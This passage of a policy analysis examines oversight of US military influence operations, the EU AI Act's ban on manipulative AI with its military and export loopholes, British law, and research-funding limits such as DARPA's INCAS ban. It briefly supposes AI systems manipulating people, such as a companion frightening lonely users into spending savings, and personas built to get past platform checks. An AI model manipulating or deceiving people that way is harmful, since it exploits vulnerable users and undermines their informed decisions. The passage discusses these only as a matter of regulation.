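The sites became less open about their sponsor. The Intercept (2026) found that some older sites had named Central Command as their sponsor, but after the 2022 exposure those that survived said only that the US government's budget funded them. The newer sites use the same wording, and Meta flagged several of their advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 named authors, although some may be real people who use pseudonyms for safety.

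It is unclear how much of the 2022 policy survives. These sites address whole regions, so the limit on broad messaging either was narrow or has weakened. The requirement to consult diplomats also works only if diplomats are able and willing to object. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, warns that the two departments want different things. Diplomats want foreigners to trust America for decades, while the military may want to fool an enemy for a few hours, as the CIA reportedly did in Iran when it planted a false story to protect the rescue of an airman.

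The Pentagon is also rewriting its main instruction on psychological operations. The 2025 Department of War memo that restored that name called for the revision by the end of September 2026 to make terminology consistent. The memo does not loosen any limits, but the revision would be a convenient opportunity to do so.

Outsiders have little chance of checking military influence operations. The DoD Office of Inspector General evaluated those of US Africa Command in July 2025 but did not publish its report, even in redacted form. The US officially admitted to the Philippines that the vaccine campaign had been "misaligned with our priorities" only after journalists exposed it and a Philippine senate committee asked about it, according to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort*.

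### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further by banning some persuasion technology outright. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI that meets all of these conditions:

- it works on people below the level of awareness, or uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques
- it seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
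- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

An AI companion that frightened lonely users into spending their savings would probably qualify. An ordinary advertisement would not, nor would most political messages, because it is hard to prove that one post changed a decision and caused significant harm.

The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs it. If a police force used a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the act would apply to that use. The act covers systems sold or used inside the EU, so a French company could generally export a manipulative system to a ministry in Africa without breaking the ban.

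Under this combination, a company that developed a strongly manipulative system in Europe could not legally sell it to advertisers there, but could sell it to an army. If the ban works, armed forces and foreign buyers will be the main customers for the worst systems. The view that states lead would then be more accurate in Europe than it is today, because the law would have removed competing commercial buyers.

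British law leaves more to ministers. The armed forces act largely under the royal prerogative, which lets ministers use certain powers without a vote in Parliament, and no British statute matches the American rule on notifying legislators within 48 hours. The Procurement Act 2023 lets a ministry exempt a contract from the act's requirements when it decides that national security demands it. A 2024 defence ministry directive makes senior officials answerable for the ethical risks of AI projects, but the ministry can still decide that a deceptive campaign is worth the risk. Britain bought audience analysis from SCL when its AI rules were looser, but a similar purchase today might leave little more public record.

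### Limits that apply before a tool exists

The ban on domestic propaganda, the reports to Congress and the consultation with embassies govern how the military uses a tool it already has. They can also affect development indirectly, because an officer who expects a refusal has less reason to order the tool. The shift from fake accounts to advertisements after 2022 is the best evidence of this, since it moved at least some of one large contractor's work towards a service that any company can buy. But the effect was too brief or too limited to stop Special Operations Command from asking for automated influence in 2025.

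A limit written into a research programme takes effect sooner, while researchers are still deciding what to build. DARPA banned simulated campaigns in its INCAS programme, though no outside law required it to, so researchers who wanted its funding had to build something else. But the ban applied only to that programme, and other parts of the Pentagon remained free to ask for such simulations.

Congress could apply a similar condition to all military research, for example by funding software that detects influence campaigns while barring work that trains models to persuade a chosen audience. This would most affect tools that private buyers don't already want, such as models of obscure foreign communities or personas that get past a platform's checks. It would do little about persuasive writing, which improves with every general model. It would also be hard to enforce, since software that forecasts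 people's reactions is useful for both detection and persuasion.
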